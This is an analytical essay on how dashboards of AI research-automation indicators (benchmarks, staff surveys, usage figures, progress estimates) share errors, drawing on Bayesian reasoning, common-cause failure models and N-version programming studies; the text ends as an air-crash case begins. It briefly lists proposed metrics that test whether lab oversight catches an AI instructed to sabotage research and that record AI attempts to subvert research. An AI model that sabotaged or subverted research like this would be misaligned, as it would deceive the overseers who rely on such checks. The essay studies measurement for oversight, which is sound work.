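# Shared sources among the indicators of AI research automation

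## The indicators and where they come from

AI research automation is the share of AI research and development work that AI systems do, with or without human direction. That work includes choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing results, and a lot of it is ordinary software engineering. A researcher who has an AI model write the code for one experiment has automated a small piece. If AI systems chose the experiments, ran them and used the results to build the next model, automation would be nearly complete. Most of this work happens inside the few companies that develop the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

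A high share does not by itself mean fast progress, because speedup (how many times faster work or progress goes with AI than without it) also depends on what remains for people to do. If the steps of a project follow one another, and AI takes over a fraction *p* of the working time and does that part *s* times faster, the project takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its former time. With *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, that is 0.28, a speedup of about 3.6. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise the speedup above 5, because people would still need a fifth of the old time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI also did the last fifth ten times faster, the speedup would rise to 10.

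Governments want early signs of automation mainly because the consequences could build up before anyone outside the companies notices them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gathered people from laboratories, government, universities and civil society in July 2025 to discuss the problem. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), describes two risks that grow with automation: people understand and control less of the research, and they have less time to react to each new capability. Participants disagreed widely about how likely a runaway acceleration is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and that preparation should start now. Governments would have particular difficulty if research sped up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the company.

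Concrete decisions also depend on these indicators. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, mentions decisions about what laboratories should have to report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement, and where to set regulatory thresholds. Some laboratories have set their own thresholds. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy sets one at the point where two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace happen in one year. Applying such a threshold requires a measurement, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values at which its published internal metrics would trigger limits.

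An indicator is a measured quantity that somebody takes as a sign of how far automation has gone or how much research has sped up. Good indicators are scarce. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, lists real-time indicators of rapid capability gains as a gap and describes the laboratories as best placed to measure the first signs. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in November 2026 that outsiders and policy makers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens within the laboratories. His written remarks appear in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

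Since no indicator is good enough alone, the usual advice is to read several together. Chan and colleagues argue that different metrics can compensate for each other's weaknesses, and Toner and colleagues propose several categories for a similar reason. The advice is sensible, but it works only if the indicators have different weaknesses. Indicators that share a weakness can agree with each other and all be wrong. A set of indicators read together to decide whether a warning is due is called a dashboard.

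### Four families of indicator

Benchmark scores are the most familiar indicator. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench consists of real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, while PaperBench, which OpenAI built, requires an AI system to replicate published research papers from scratch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Scores can give early warning of automation, since a model has to be capable of a task before anyone delegates it. But benchmarks cover research work unevenly. Toner and colleagues knew of none for coming up with research ideas or setting a research strategy, which may be the last steps to be automated.

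Laboratories also survey their own researchers about speedup. Chan and colleagues suggest asking about the percentage speedup on a given task, the hours saved per week, and how far AI tools could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Respondents have the advantage of seeing automation at first hand, but they have to estimate how the same week would have gone without AI, which nobody observed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size and the framing of the survey among other problems.

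Internal usage figures come from a laboratory's daily work. They include the share of code that AI writes, the size of the tasks that staff delegate to it, how often a person has to step in, and how much computing capacity goes to AI agents doing research. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish some figures of this kind, and Anthropic's cover the role of AI in its development work. Unlike benchmark scores, these figures reflect real use, but they lag because they count only work that staff have already handed over.

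Estimates of the rate of progress concern the output of research rather than how people do it. They measure whether models are improving faster than they used to. Analysts can track how much less computation it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance, or they can use a capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which METR used to estimate the company's recent rate of improvement, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A faster rate may not come from automation, since better data, new algorithms or larger training runs can also produce one.

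### What only a laboratory can supply

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, grouped by collection method. Five are experimental: performance on AI research tasks; comparisons of people, AI systems and mixed teams on such tasks; tests of whether a laboratory's oversight would catch an AI system instructed to sabotage research; evaluations of misaligned behaviour; and yearly reductions in the computation needed for a given level of performance. Two rely on surveys, one about staff productivity and one about AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Three are operational: how researchers use their time, defects in AI-generated work, and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert real research. Four are organisational: researcher headcount, the distribution of computing capacity across activities, computing costs as a share of research spending, and lists of what AI systems may do with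 or without human approval.

The indicators are grouped here by method, and one company can be the source for several methods. Outsiders can measure or estimate six of the fourteen, at least partly. They already run capability and misalignment evaluations and some comparisons with human workers, they can estimate gains in computational efficiency from published results, and they can make rough estimates of headcount and computing use from public sources. The other eight (the sabotage tests, both surveys, all three operational metrics, the spending share and the permission lists) require access to the laboratory's staff, systems or financial records. Chan and colleagues do not give this count, but it follows fairly directly from their descriptions. Outsiders' evidence on even the six is weaker when a model is unreleased, because they can test only what a laboratory lets them use, and laboratories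 often use new models internally before release.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory figures are hard to verify, since a laboratory could understate automation for fear of government intervention. A laboratory could also be tempted to overstate it, because strong results help with marketing and recruitment. Readers therefore cannot safely correct every laboratory figure in the same direction.

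Toner and colleagues judged that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, was not enough to measure, understand or forecast the course of automation. Almost everything outsiders knew came from information that companies chose to release. That judgement came out of a workshop in mid-2025. Laboratories have published more internal metrics since then, which has improved the supply of evidence somewhat, but most of it still comes from laboratories reporting on themselves.

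More data may not settle the larger dispute, because Toner and colleagues found that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a plateau can each explain away contrary evidence. When AI models in 2025 struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people expecting a plateau could see limited general intelligence, while those expecting explosive progress could see poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. A rising share of automated tasks looks like compounding progress to people who expect explosive growth, but those who expect a plateau may think AI is only working through the tasks that are easy to specify and check, and will stall after that.

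That dispute is about what the indicators imply for the future. An earlier problem is whether they describe the present correctly. More data can help a good deal with this, provided it comes from other sources.

### Five things that indicators can share

An indicator's provenance is who built the measuring instrument, who supplied the data, who scored the results, and who decided what to publish. The statistical assumptions used to draw a conclusion from the data also matter. When indicators have any of these in common, they can have a shared error, meaning one mistake that moves several of them in the same direction.

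Indicators most plainly share a source when they use the same raw data. Analysts compute a capability index from benchmark scores, so a rise in the index largely reflects the same change as a rise in the scores. The benchmarks can also overlap, because several take their tasks from public sources such as GitHub, the competition site Kaggle and published papers. Chan and colleagues warn that this material may leak into the models' training data. A leak from GitHub could inflate scores on every benchmark that uses GitHub problems, and therefore the index computed from those scores.

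Two indicators can use different data and still depend on the same measuring instrument, such as a questionnaire, a test set or a rating scale. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers one such scale. It lists over sixty research tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A 3 means AI does large chunks of the task under close human direction, and a 4 means it completes most of the task from a high-level request. The current ratings are the authors' own, and they call them quite subjective. A common scale would let people compare laboratories, which is risky while each one defines its categories differently. But if the line between 3 and 4 is vague, and staff everywhere apply it more generously as they get used to AI agents, every laboratory's figure will drift upward together, and agreement between laboratories won't be evidence that the ratings are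 right.

The rater is the person or AI model that turns raw material into a number. In a survey of speedup, researchers rate themselves, and the same researchers may also judge how much of a project AI led. AI models are also common raters. Toner and colleagues describe laboratories using them at massive scale to grade solutions and filter training data. If a laboratory used one model both to grade benchmark answers and to classify its work logs, leniency in that model would raise both numbers.

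Shared statistical assumptions are harder to spot, because analysts can make the same one about unrelated data. Someone extrapolating time horizons and someone averaging survey answers may both assume that speeding up tasks speeds up research by the same factor. In the project described earlier, where people keep a fifth of the work, a tenfold speedup on the tasks that AI takes over makes the whole project only 3.6 times faster. Both analysts would overestimate the speedup, and they wouldn't find the error by checking their raw data.

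Selective publication can mislead readers even when every figure is accurate. If a laboratory tracks twelve figures, six rising and six flat, and releases only four of the rising ones, its readers will see no sign of the flat ones. Toner and colleagues note that companies may have incentives to share selectively, for example to attract investment. Commercial secrecy can have a similar effect without any intent to mislead. Outside review only partly solves this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

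The table gives the typical provenance of each family.

| Family | Raw data | Measuring instrument | Rater | Statistical assumptions | Decision to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Model outputs on fixed tasks, many of them from public sites | Test sets from outsiders or laboratories, plus the software that runs the model | Automatic tests, people or an AI judge | The tasks stand in for real research | The laboratory for its own tests, outsiders for theirs |
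| Surveys of speedup | Staff members' estimates | The laboratory's questionnaire | The staff themselves | Respondents resemble their colleagues and can judge how work would go without AI | The laboratory |
| Internal usage figures | The laboratory's code, logs and computing records | The laboratory's tracking software and categories | Staff or an AI classifier | The counted share reflects how much the work matters | The laboratory |
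| Estimates of the rate of progress | Benchmark scores, sometimes for unreleased models, and computing records | A capability index or a measure of computational efficiency | Whoever scored the benchmarks | The earlier trend would have continued, and index points mean the same throughout | The laboratory for unreleased models, outsiders for public scores |

Estimates of the rate of progress take much of their raw data and their raters from benchmark scores, and the laboratory appears in the last column of every row. An individual indicator can depend less on shared sources than is usual for its type. For example, an outside team that runs its own benchmark on a released model needs little from the laboratory beyond access. Figures from two laboratories have separate raw data and publishers, although they may still share an instrument and assumptions. If a benchmark score, a staff survey,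 a usage figure and an estimate of the rate of progress all rise in the same quarter, they may amount to fewer than four independent pieces of evidence.

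## How much agreement between dependent sources proves

In section 265 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who buys several copies of the same newspaper to make sure a story is true. The first copy gives him some evidence, since newspapers usually get their headlines right, but the others add none, because the press would have printed the same headline on every copy whether or not the story was true. Wittgenstein uses the example to argue that someone who checks a half-remembered train time by picturing the timetable is only consulting the same memory again. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* paraphrases the principle as saying that justification consists in appealing to something independent.

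Few indicators of AI research automation are exact copies of one another. They usually overlap in part, like two newspaper reports where the second paper sent its own reporter but also borrowed some paragraphs from the first. The second report adds evidence, but less than if it had borrowed nothing. How much less depends on what the two reports have in common, and can be calculated using probability theory.

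### Harmless and harmful correlation

Two reports are conditionally independent if, given the true state of affairs, learning one report doesn't change the probability of the other. In symbols, P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, *H*) = P(*E*₂ | *H*), where *H* is the true state, *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the reports, and the vertical bar means "given". Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, use this condition to define independent scientific instruments. An independent instrument may well be wrong, but other instruments' reports don't influence its own.

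Suppose an observer knew that AI had doubled the pace of research at a laboratory, and then learned that the staff survey put the speedup at 2.6x. If this makes her expect the laboratory's usage figures to be too high as well, the two indicators aren't conditionally independent. They probably share a source of error, such as enthusiasm that affects both how staff answer the survey and how they label their work.

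Conditionally independent indicators can still be strongly correlated. Suppose two indicators each have independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the true speedup varies over several years with a standard deviation of 0.6. The correlation between their readings is then 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.3²), or 0.8, because both follow the true speedup. This correlation is welcome. Correlation is harmful if it remains when the true speedup is constant.

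Correlations between experts' opinions can reflect both skill and common error, and they don't show how much of the agreement comes from each. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled why experts agree and found that the most important factor was correlation among the pieces of information the experts use. In one experiment they describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the magazine's yearly page sales from the same five facts, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

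### Why a copied report adds nothing

The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability of receiving it if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds on the hypothesis before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that AI has at least doubled the pace of research at some laboratory. An indicator then crosses its warning line. It had an 80% chance of doing so if the hypothesis was true and a 20% chance if it was false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 makes them 1 to 1, so the reader should now give the hypothesis a 50% chance.

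The ratio for a second warning is P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, *H*) divided by P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, not-*H*), which takes the first warning into account. If the indicators are conditionally independent, the first warning doesn't change these probabilities, so the ratio is 4 again and the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. A third independent warning would raise the probability to 94%. But if the second warning is a copy of the first, it was certain to follow whether or not the hypothesis was true, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

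Partial dependence falls between these cases. Suppose two indicators use the same questionnaire, so that after the first gives a warning, the second has a 90% chance of giving one too if the hypothesis is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The second warning then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which raises the reader's probability for the hypothesis from 50% to 60%.

Treating dependent reports as independent can lead to serious mistakes. Someone who received five copies of one warning and multiplied all five likelihood ratios would raise their probability from 20% to more than 99%, when the evidence supports only 50%. Counting each silent alarm as separate evidence that nothing is wrong is the same mistake if the alarms share a fault.

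### Five indicators from one laboratory

Most indicators of automation give a quantity instead of a yes or no, so a version of the argument for averages is useful. In an invented example, a laboratory publishes five estimates of the speedup in its research progress, and they average 1.5x. All five contain the same shared error, which has a standard deviation of 0.4. Each also has its own noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is unrelated to the noise in the others.

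Variances of unrelated errors add, so each estimate has a total error variance of 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25, which is a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation *r* between the errors of any two estimates is the fraction of that variance they share, which is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

An average of *n* such readings is less precise than it looks. Let each error have standard deviation σ and each pair of errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of *n* variances, each equal to σ², and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *r*σ². Dividing the sum by *n* to get the average divides its variance by *n*², which gives

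variance of the average = σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

The effective number is how many fully independent indicators would be as informative as the dependent ones at hand. An average of that many independent readings would have a variance of σ² divided by the effective number. Setting the two variances equal gives

effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0 this is *n*, and with *r* = 1 it is 1, as with the newspapers. For the five estimates it is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.64), or about 1.4.

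An analyst who treated the five as independent would give their average a standard deviation of 0.5/√5, or 0.22, when the correct figure is 0.42. If the errors are normally distributed and the analyst had no prior view about the speedup (a "flat prior"), the first figure implies about a 1% chance that the true speedup exceeds 2x, and the correct figure implies about 12%. A government deciding whether to prepare for a doubling of research speed might reasonably ignore a 1% chance, but would find a 12% chance much harder to ignore.

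More estimates from the same source hardly help. The table assumes that the average stays at 1.5x as their number grows.

| Number of indicators | Standard deviation if treated as independent | Correct standard deviation | Effective number | Chance of a true speedup above 2x if treated as independent | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 1.4 | 1.3% | 12% |
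| 10 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 0.08% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.6 | practically zero | 11% |

Averaging reduces the separate noise, which partly cancels across estimates, but not the shared error. The variance of the average also equals 0.4² + 0.3²/*n*. Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows, so the standard deviation never falls below 0.4. The effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, which is about 1.56 here, so even a hundred indicators from this laboratory would be worth less than two independent ones.

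Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources whose errors jointly follow a normal distribution is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They described the upper bounds on precision as remarkably low. The value of each further source can also fall quickly, and a decision maker who keeps adding sources may remain far from the position of someone who knows the truth. In the *Time* experiment, thirteen forecasters with a correlation of 0.60 would have been equivalent to only about 1.6 independent ones if all of that correlation had come from shared error. Some of it presumably came from skill, so the real number was probably higher.

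Broomell and Budescu point out that a model Hogarth published in 1978 leads to essentially the same formula. Hogarth used the model to decide whom to add to a panel of experts. An expert who lowers the panel's average correlation can be a better addition than the expert with the best individual record. That is a good reason to add an outside indicator to a laboratory's dashboard, even a rather noisy one.

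Correcting for dependence can make the situation look more or less alarming. The average is still 1.5x, and the extra uncertainty extends in both directions, so there is also a 12% chance that the true speedup is below 1x, meaning that AI slows research down. If the five estimates had averaged 2.5x, correcting for dependence would have lowered the probability of a speedup above 2x from about 99% to 88%, slightly weakening the case for alarm.

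Prior opinions also matter more when sources are dependent. Consider a sceptic whose best guess before seeing the data is a speedup of 1.1x, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Five independent estimates averaging 1.5x should raise her guess to about 1.4x, but the five dependent ones should raise it only to about 1.3x. She and an enthusiast could both be reasonable and still disagree after many laboratory publications.

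### Is varied evidence always better?

The calculation with five indicators supports the variety-of-evidence thesis, an old idea in the philosophy of science that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence, if all else is equal. Landes (2021) traces classical treatments of the thesis to John Maynard Keynes, Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, among others. But the calculation took the size of each error as given, and people often don't know whether a source is reliable. Philosophers disagree about whether the thesis still holds in that case.

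Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, found that one instrument can confirm a hypothesis more than several independent instruments. In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable or a randomiser, and nobody knows which. A randomiser gives a positive report with some fixed probability, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If one instrument gives two positive reports, they are evidence about both the hypothesis and the instrument, since a randomiser could have given conflicting reports.

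Sometimes the second effect is strong enough to reverse the thesis. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, an unreliable instrument reports at random and is positive 20% of the time, and the hypothesis starts at 50%. One positive report raises the hypothesis to 69%. Positive reports from two independent instruments raise it to 84%, but two from the same instrument raise it to 88%. An unreliable instrument would give two positives only 4% of the time, so the second report raises the chance that the instrument is reliable from 38% to 76%. With two separate instruments, each report gives less reason to trust the other instrument than a repeated report gives to trust a single one. The reversal happens whenever the chance that an instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that an unreliable one gives a negative report, exceeds one half. Here the product is 0.8 × 0.8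 = 0.64.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that bad sources behave like this. If an economist calculates the same correlation twice from the same data, the answers will match, but that is no reason to trust the data. Claveau's other example is the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 seemed to show that neutrinos travel faster than light. Physicists suspected an undiscovered fault in the set-up. If OPERA had repeated the identical experiment and got the same result, they would not have been reassured, because the same fault would have produced it again.

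Claveau therefore replaced the randomiser with a source that is always biased in the same direction. A second report from the same source then doesn't change the likelihood ratio. The probability of the hypothesis in the numerical example would stay at 69%, and two independent sources would always provide stronger evidence than one source used twice. This model seems more realistic for indicators of AI research automation. A questionnaire that leads staff to overestimate their speedup will probably do so next quarter as well, so a steady series of high answers is poor evidence that the questionnaire works.

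Most sources are only partly independent, however. ICARUS, another experiment that measured the speed of neutrinos, used the same CERN beam as OPERA but a different detector. A fault in the beam could have misled both teams, while a fault in OPERA's detector could have misled only OPERA's team. Claveau extended his model to cover such cases by letting the two sources' reliability be partly linked.

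A little more independence can sometimes reduce confirmation, which is another problem for the thesis. Suppose a source has only a 5% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source has a 90% chance of being biased towards a positive report. By Claveau's formula, one positive report multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by about 1.06. After a second positive report from a source that is only slightly independent of the first, the combined multiplier is about 1.05. The second report makes the hypothesis a little less likely because it is mainly evidence that both sources are biased. The effect is tiny in this example, and the sources are very unreliable. In Claveau's model, extra independence can reduce confirmation only if a source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable, and he suggests that one could read the result as a warning against very weak sources instead of a refutation of the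 thesis.

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, later showed that this defence doesn't work in general. They took into account that evidence usually concerns a consequence of a hypothesis, which may not appear even if the hypothesis is true. In one example, a hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and a single source is 75% likely to be reliable. The hypothesis has two possible consequences, each of which appears a third of the time if it is true and 1% of the time if it is false. A positive report about one consequence raises the hypothesis's probability to 79%. If the same source then gives a positive report about the other consequence, the probability falls to 67%, whereas repeating the first test would have left it at 79%.

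The fall occurs because the source has reported two fairly rare things happening together, and a source that gives positive reports regardless of the facts would explain both reports. The chance of such a bias starts at 8%, rises to 39% after the first report and reaches 67% after the second. Something similar could happen when a laboratory uses an AI model to rate its own research records. If the model finds several unusual signs of automation in one month, that could mean research has changed or that the model has become lenient, so five different signs from one rater could in principle be weaker evidence than one of them alone.

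Researchers also dispute how often such reversals happen. Landes argues that the measure of partial independence in Claveau's 2013 model is inconsistent, and that the model's counterexamples disappear with a more natural measure. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* instead changes the model so that reliable instruments make some random errors and biased ones occasionally report against their bias. The thesis still fails, but in considerably fewer cases. The paper also criticises Bovens and Hartmann's model because in it a long series of agreeing reports from one instrument never looks too good to be true. Claveau and Grenier keep the thesis as a rule of thumb with exceptions. In the version of their model least favourable to the thesis, extra variety still helps in about three quarters of the possible combinations of values, although they caution that such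 shares are not probabilities.

For a dashboard, the rule of thumb is good enough to justify looking for varied sources. None of the exceptions supports counting five indicators from one laboratory as five independent pieces of evidence. Bovens and Hartmann's exception comes closest, but it applies only if a bad source is erratic, and the worrying errors in laboratory indicators are mostly steady.

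### Why nobody can simply look up the correlation

The correct answer of 12% in the five-indicator example depended on knowing that the shared error had a standard deviation of 0.4. In practice an analyst sees only the readings, say 1.1x, 1.3x, 1.5x, 1.7x and 1.9x. Their standard deviation is about 0.32, which is a decent estimate of the separate noise. The shared error does not affect this scatter, because it moved all five readings by the same amount. An analyst who relied on the scatter alone would give the average a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the errors are normal, that would put the chance of a true speedup above 2x at roughly 0.02%, which is even further off than the earlier 1%.

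Watching the indicators for longer doesn't solve the problem. If all five rise over two years, the true speedup may have risen, the shared error may have grown, or both. Correlation between their movements is harmless when it comes from the true speedup and harmful when it comes from shared error, but the measured correlation combines the two. Separating them requires knowing the true speedup at least some of the time, which would make the indicators much less necessary.

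Researchers can measure dependence where the truth later becomes known, as with many forecasts. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed expert judgements about quantities whose true values were later established, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well their panel performed. Nobody has a comparable record of past dashboards for research speedup, so researchers cannot check how often agreeing indicators were right.

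Analysts must therefore judge *r* themselves, mainly from what they know about provenance. People can do this with some skill. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) tested several methods of eliciting correlations. Asking people for the correlation directly gave less variable answers than deriving it from other judgements, and experience with the variables and training in the method both helped somewhat. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that averaging several people's judgements improved accuracy much more than averaging several methods used by one person. This suggests asking several people to judge how strongly a laboratory's indicators depend on each other, preferably including some from outside it.

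A rough judgement of *r* is often enough, because most of the error comes from assuming that it is zero. If each of the five estimates keeps its total standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of a true speedup above 2x is 1.3% at *r* = 0, about 5% at 0.2, 12% at 0.64 and 15% at 0.9. An analyst who assumes *r* is zero will therefore miss most of the risk, while two who disagree about whether it is 0.6 or 0.9 will still give similar warnings.

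## Common-mode failure and the silent dashboard

Governments would probably use a dashboard mostly as a set of alarms. They would expect at least one indicator to cross its warning line if AI research sped up dangerously, and would assume that nothing urgent had happened if none did. A dashboard gives false reassurance when it shows no alarm even though the event it is meant to detect has happened. Shared error makes this more likely, and the effect can be larger than it is for averages. In the example of five speedup estimates from one laboratory, ignoring the shared error understated the risk about ninefold. With five alarms, ignoring a fairly modest amount of shared error can understate it sixtyfold.

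### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers install spare components so that one failure doesn't stop a whole system. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several of them, such as a flood that stops a pump and its two spares because all three are in the same basement. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. A fourth part would have helped only if the vibration had not affected it.

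The beta-factor model is a simple way to calculate such risks. It assumes that a fixed fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that strike all the components together, and that the rest occur independently. If each component fails with probability *Q*, a common cause disables all of them with probability β*Q*, and each fails separately with probability (1 − β)*Q*. When these probabilities are small,

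probability that all *n* fail ≈ β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)ⁿ.

Suppose a dashboard has five alarms, and each misses a dangerous acceleration 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all five alarms miss it 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If a tenth of each alarm's misses come from a cause that disables all five, that cause alone makes the dashboard fail 2% of the time (0.1 × 0.2). Separate failures add only about 0.02% (0.18⁵), so the dashboard fails about sixty times as often as it would with independent alarms.

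| Number of alarms | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses are common-cause | All miss, if half are common-cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.2% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

Extra alarms soon stop helping, much as extra estimates did when the effective number reached its ceiling.

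Using the same figures, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a dangerous acceleration has already happened, and assume for simplicity that the alarms never sound falsely. If five independent alarms are silent, that chance should fall to about 0.008%. If a tenth of the misses have a common cause, it should fall only to about 0.5%. If half of them do, it should fall to about 2.4%, compared with 4.8% after a single silent alarm.

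Engineers can estimate β from records of past failures in similar equipment. Without such records for dashboards, the 10% here is only an illustration. Indicators that share staff, raters and a publisher could easily have a higher β. The model is also crude because it assumes a common cause affects every component, when many real causes affect only some.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

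Software engineers once hoped that programs written separately would fail independently. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 programs written by students, nine from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California at Irvine.

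The task was a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor, and to output 240 intermediate results along with the decision. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on one million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever any of the 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

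Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. To calculate how often failures should coincide by chance, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate *p*ᵢ as its probability of failing on any given input. If failures are independent, the probability *P*₀ that no program fails is the product of the terms (1 − *p*ᵢ). If *P*₁ is the probability that exactly one fails, the probability that more than one fails is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁.

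If the programs failed independently, about 127 coincident failures would be expected in a million inputs, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. An excess of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

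About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the common faults in the preliminary analysis all appeared at both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong with limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had improved using lessons from an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility was that testing catches individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so the faults that remain after testing are more likely to be shared.

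The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, notably Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the student programmers' working methods casual, the problem small and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate, and Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Avizienis and his colleague Michael Lyu also cited a UCLA experiment with six versions, in which they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

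Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults misses the point, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence in the published papers that the UCLA team had tested for independence. They also cited a NASA-led study of twenty programs that had rejected independence too, and one of the critics had been on the study's team. The reply is one side's account of the dispute, but the NASA result is hard to attribute to careless classroom work, because those programmers used a method closely related to the one the critics favoured.

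Redundancy still helped a great deal in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, while the average group of three, using majority voting, failed on about 40. The published failure rates imply that if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about 1. Anyone who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the remaining failures roughly fortyfold.

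AI systems also make the same mistakes as one another. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five AI coding tools running 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. These 48 programs produced 429 coincident failures in a million inputs, against an expected 115. Many of the programs used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, and this mistake appeared across languages and tools.

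Majority voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Some of that gain was easy, because any two better programs could outvote the single very bad one that accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. The worst groups still failed 419 times.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three versions achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the versions had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all three. Rating work logs is a different task from writing code, but a laboratory would probably also remove less error by having one model rate its logs several times than by using several models.

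The experiments suggest that organisational separation is a weak guarantee of independence. Two laboratories could design their staff surveys without any contact and still ask the same ambiguous question about how much faster AI makes people, and staff at both could misread it in the same way. The experiments' method is harder to apply to AI research. Knight and Leveson could count coincident errors because they had a reference program and a million trials, whereas analysts have no reference value for the true speedup and only one history to observe.

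### Two frozen sensors

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 flying as XL Airways Germany Flight 888T crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) published its findings in *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010), and the aviation writer Albright (2016) reproduces many of them.

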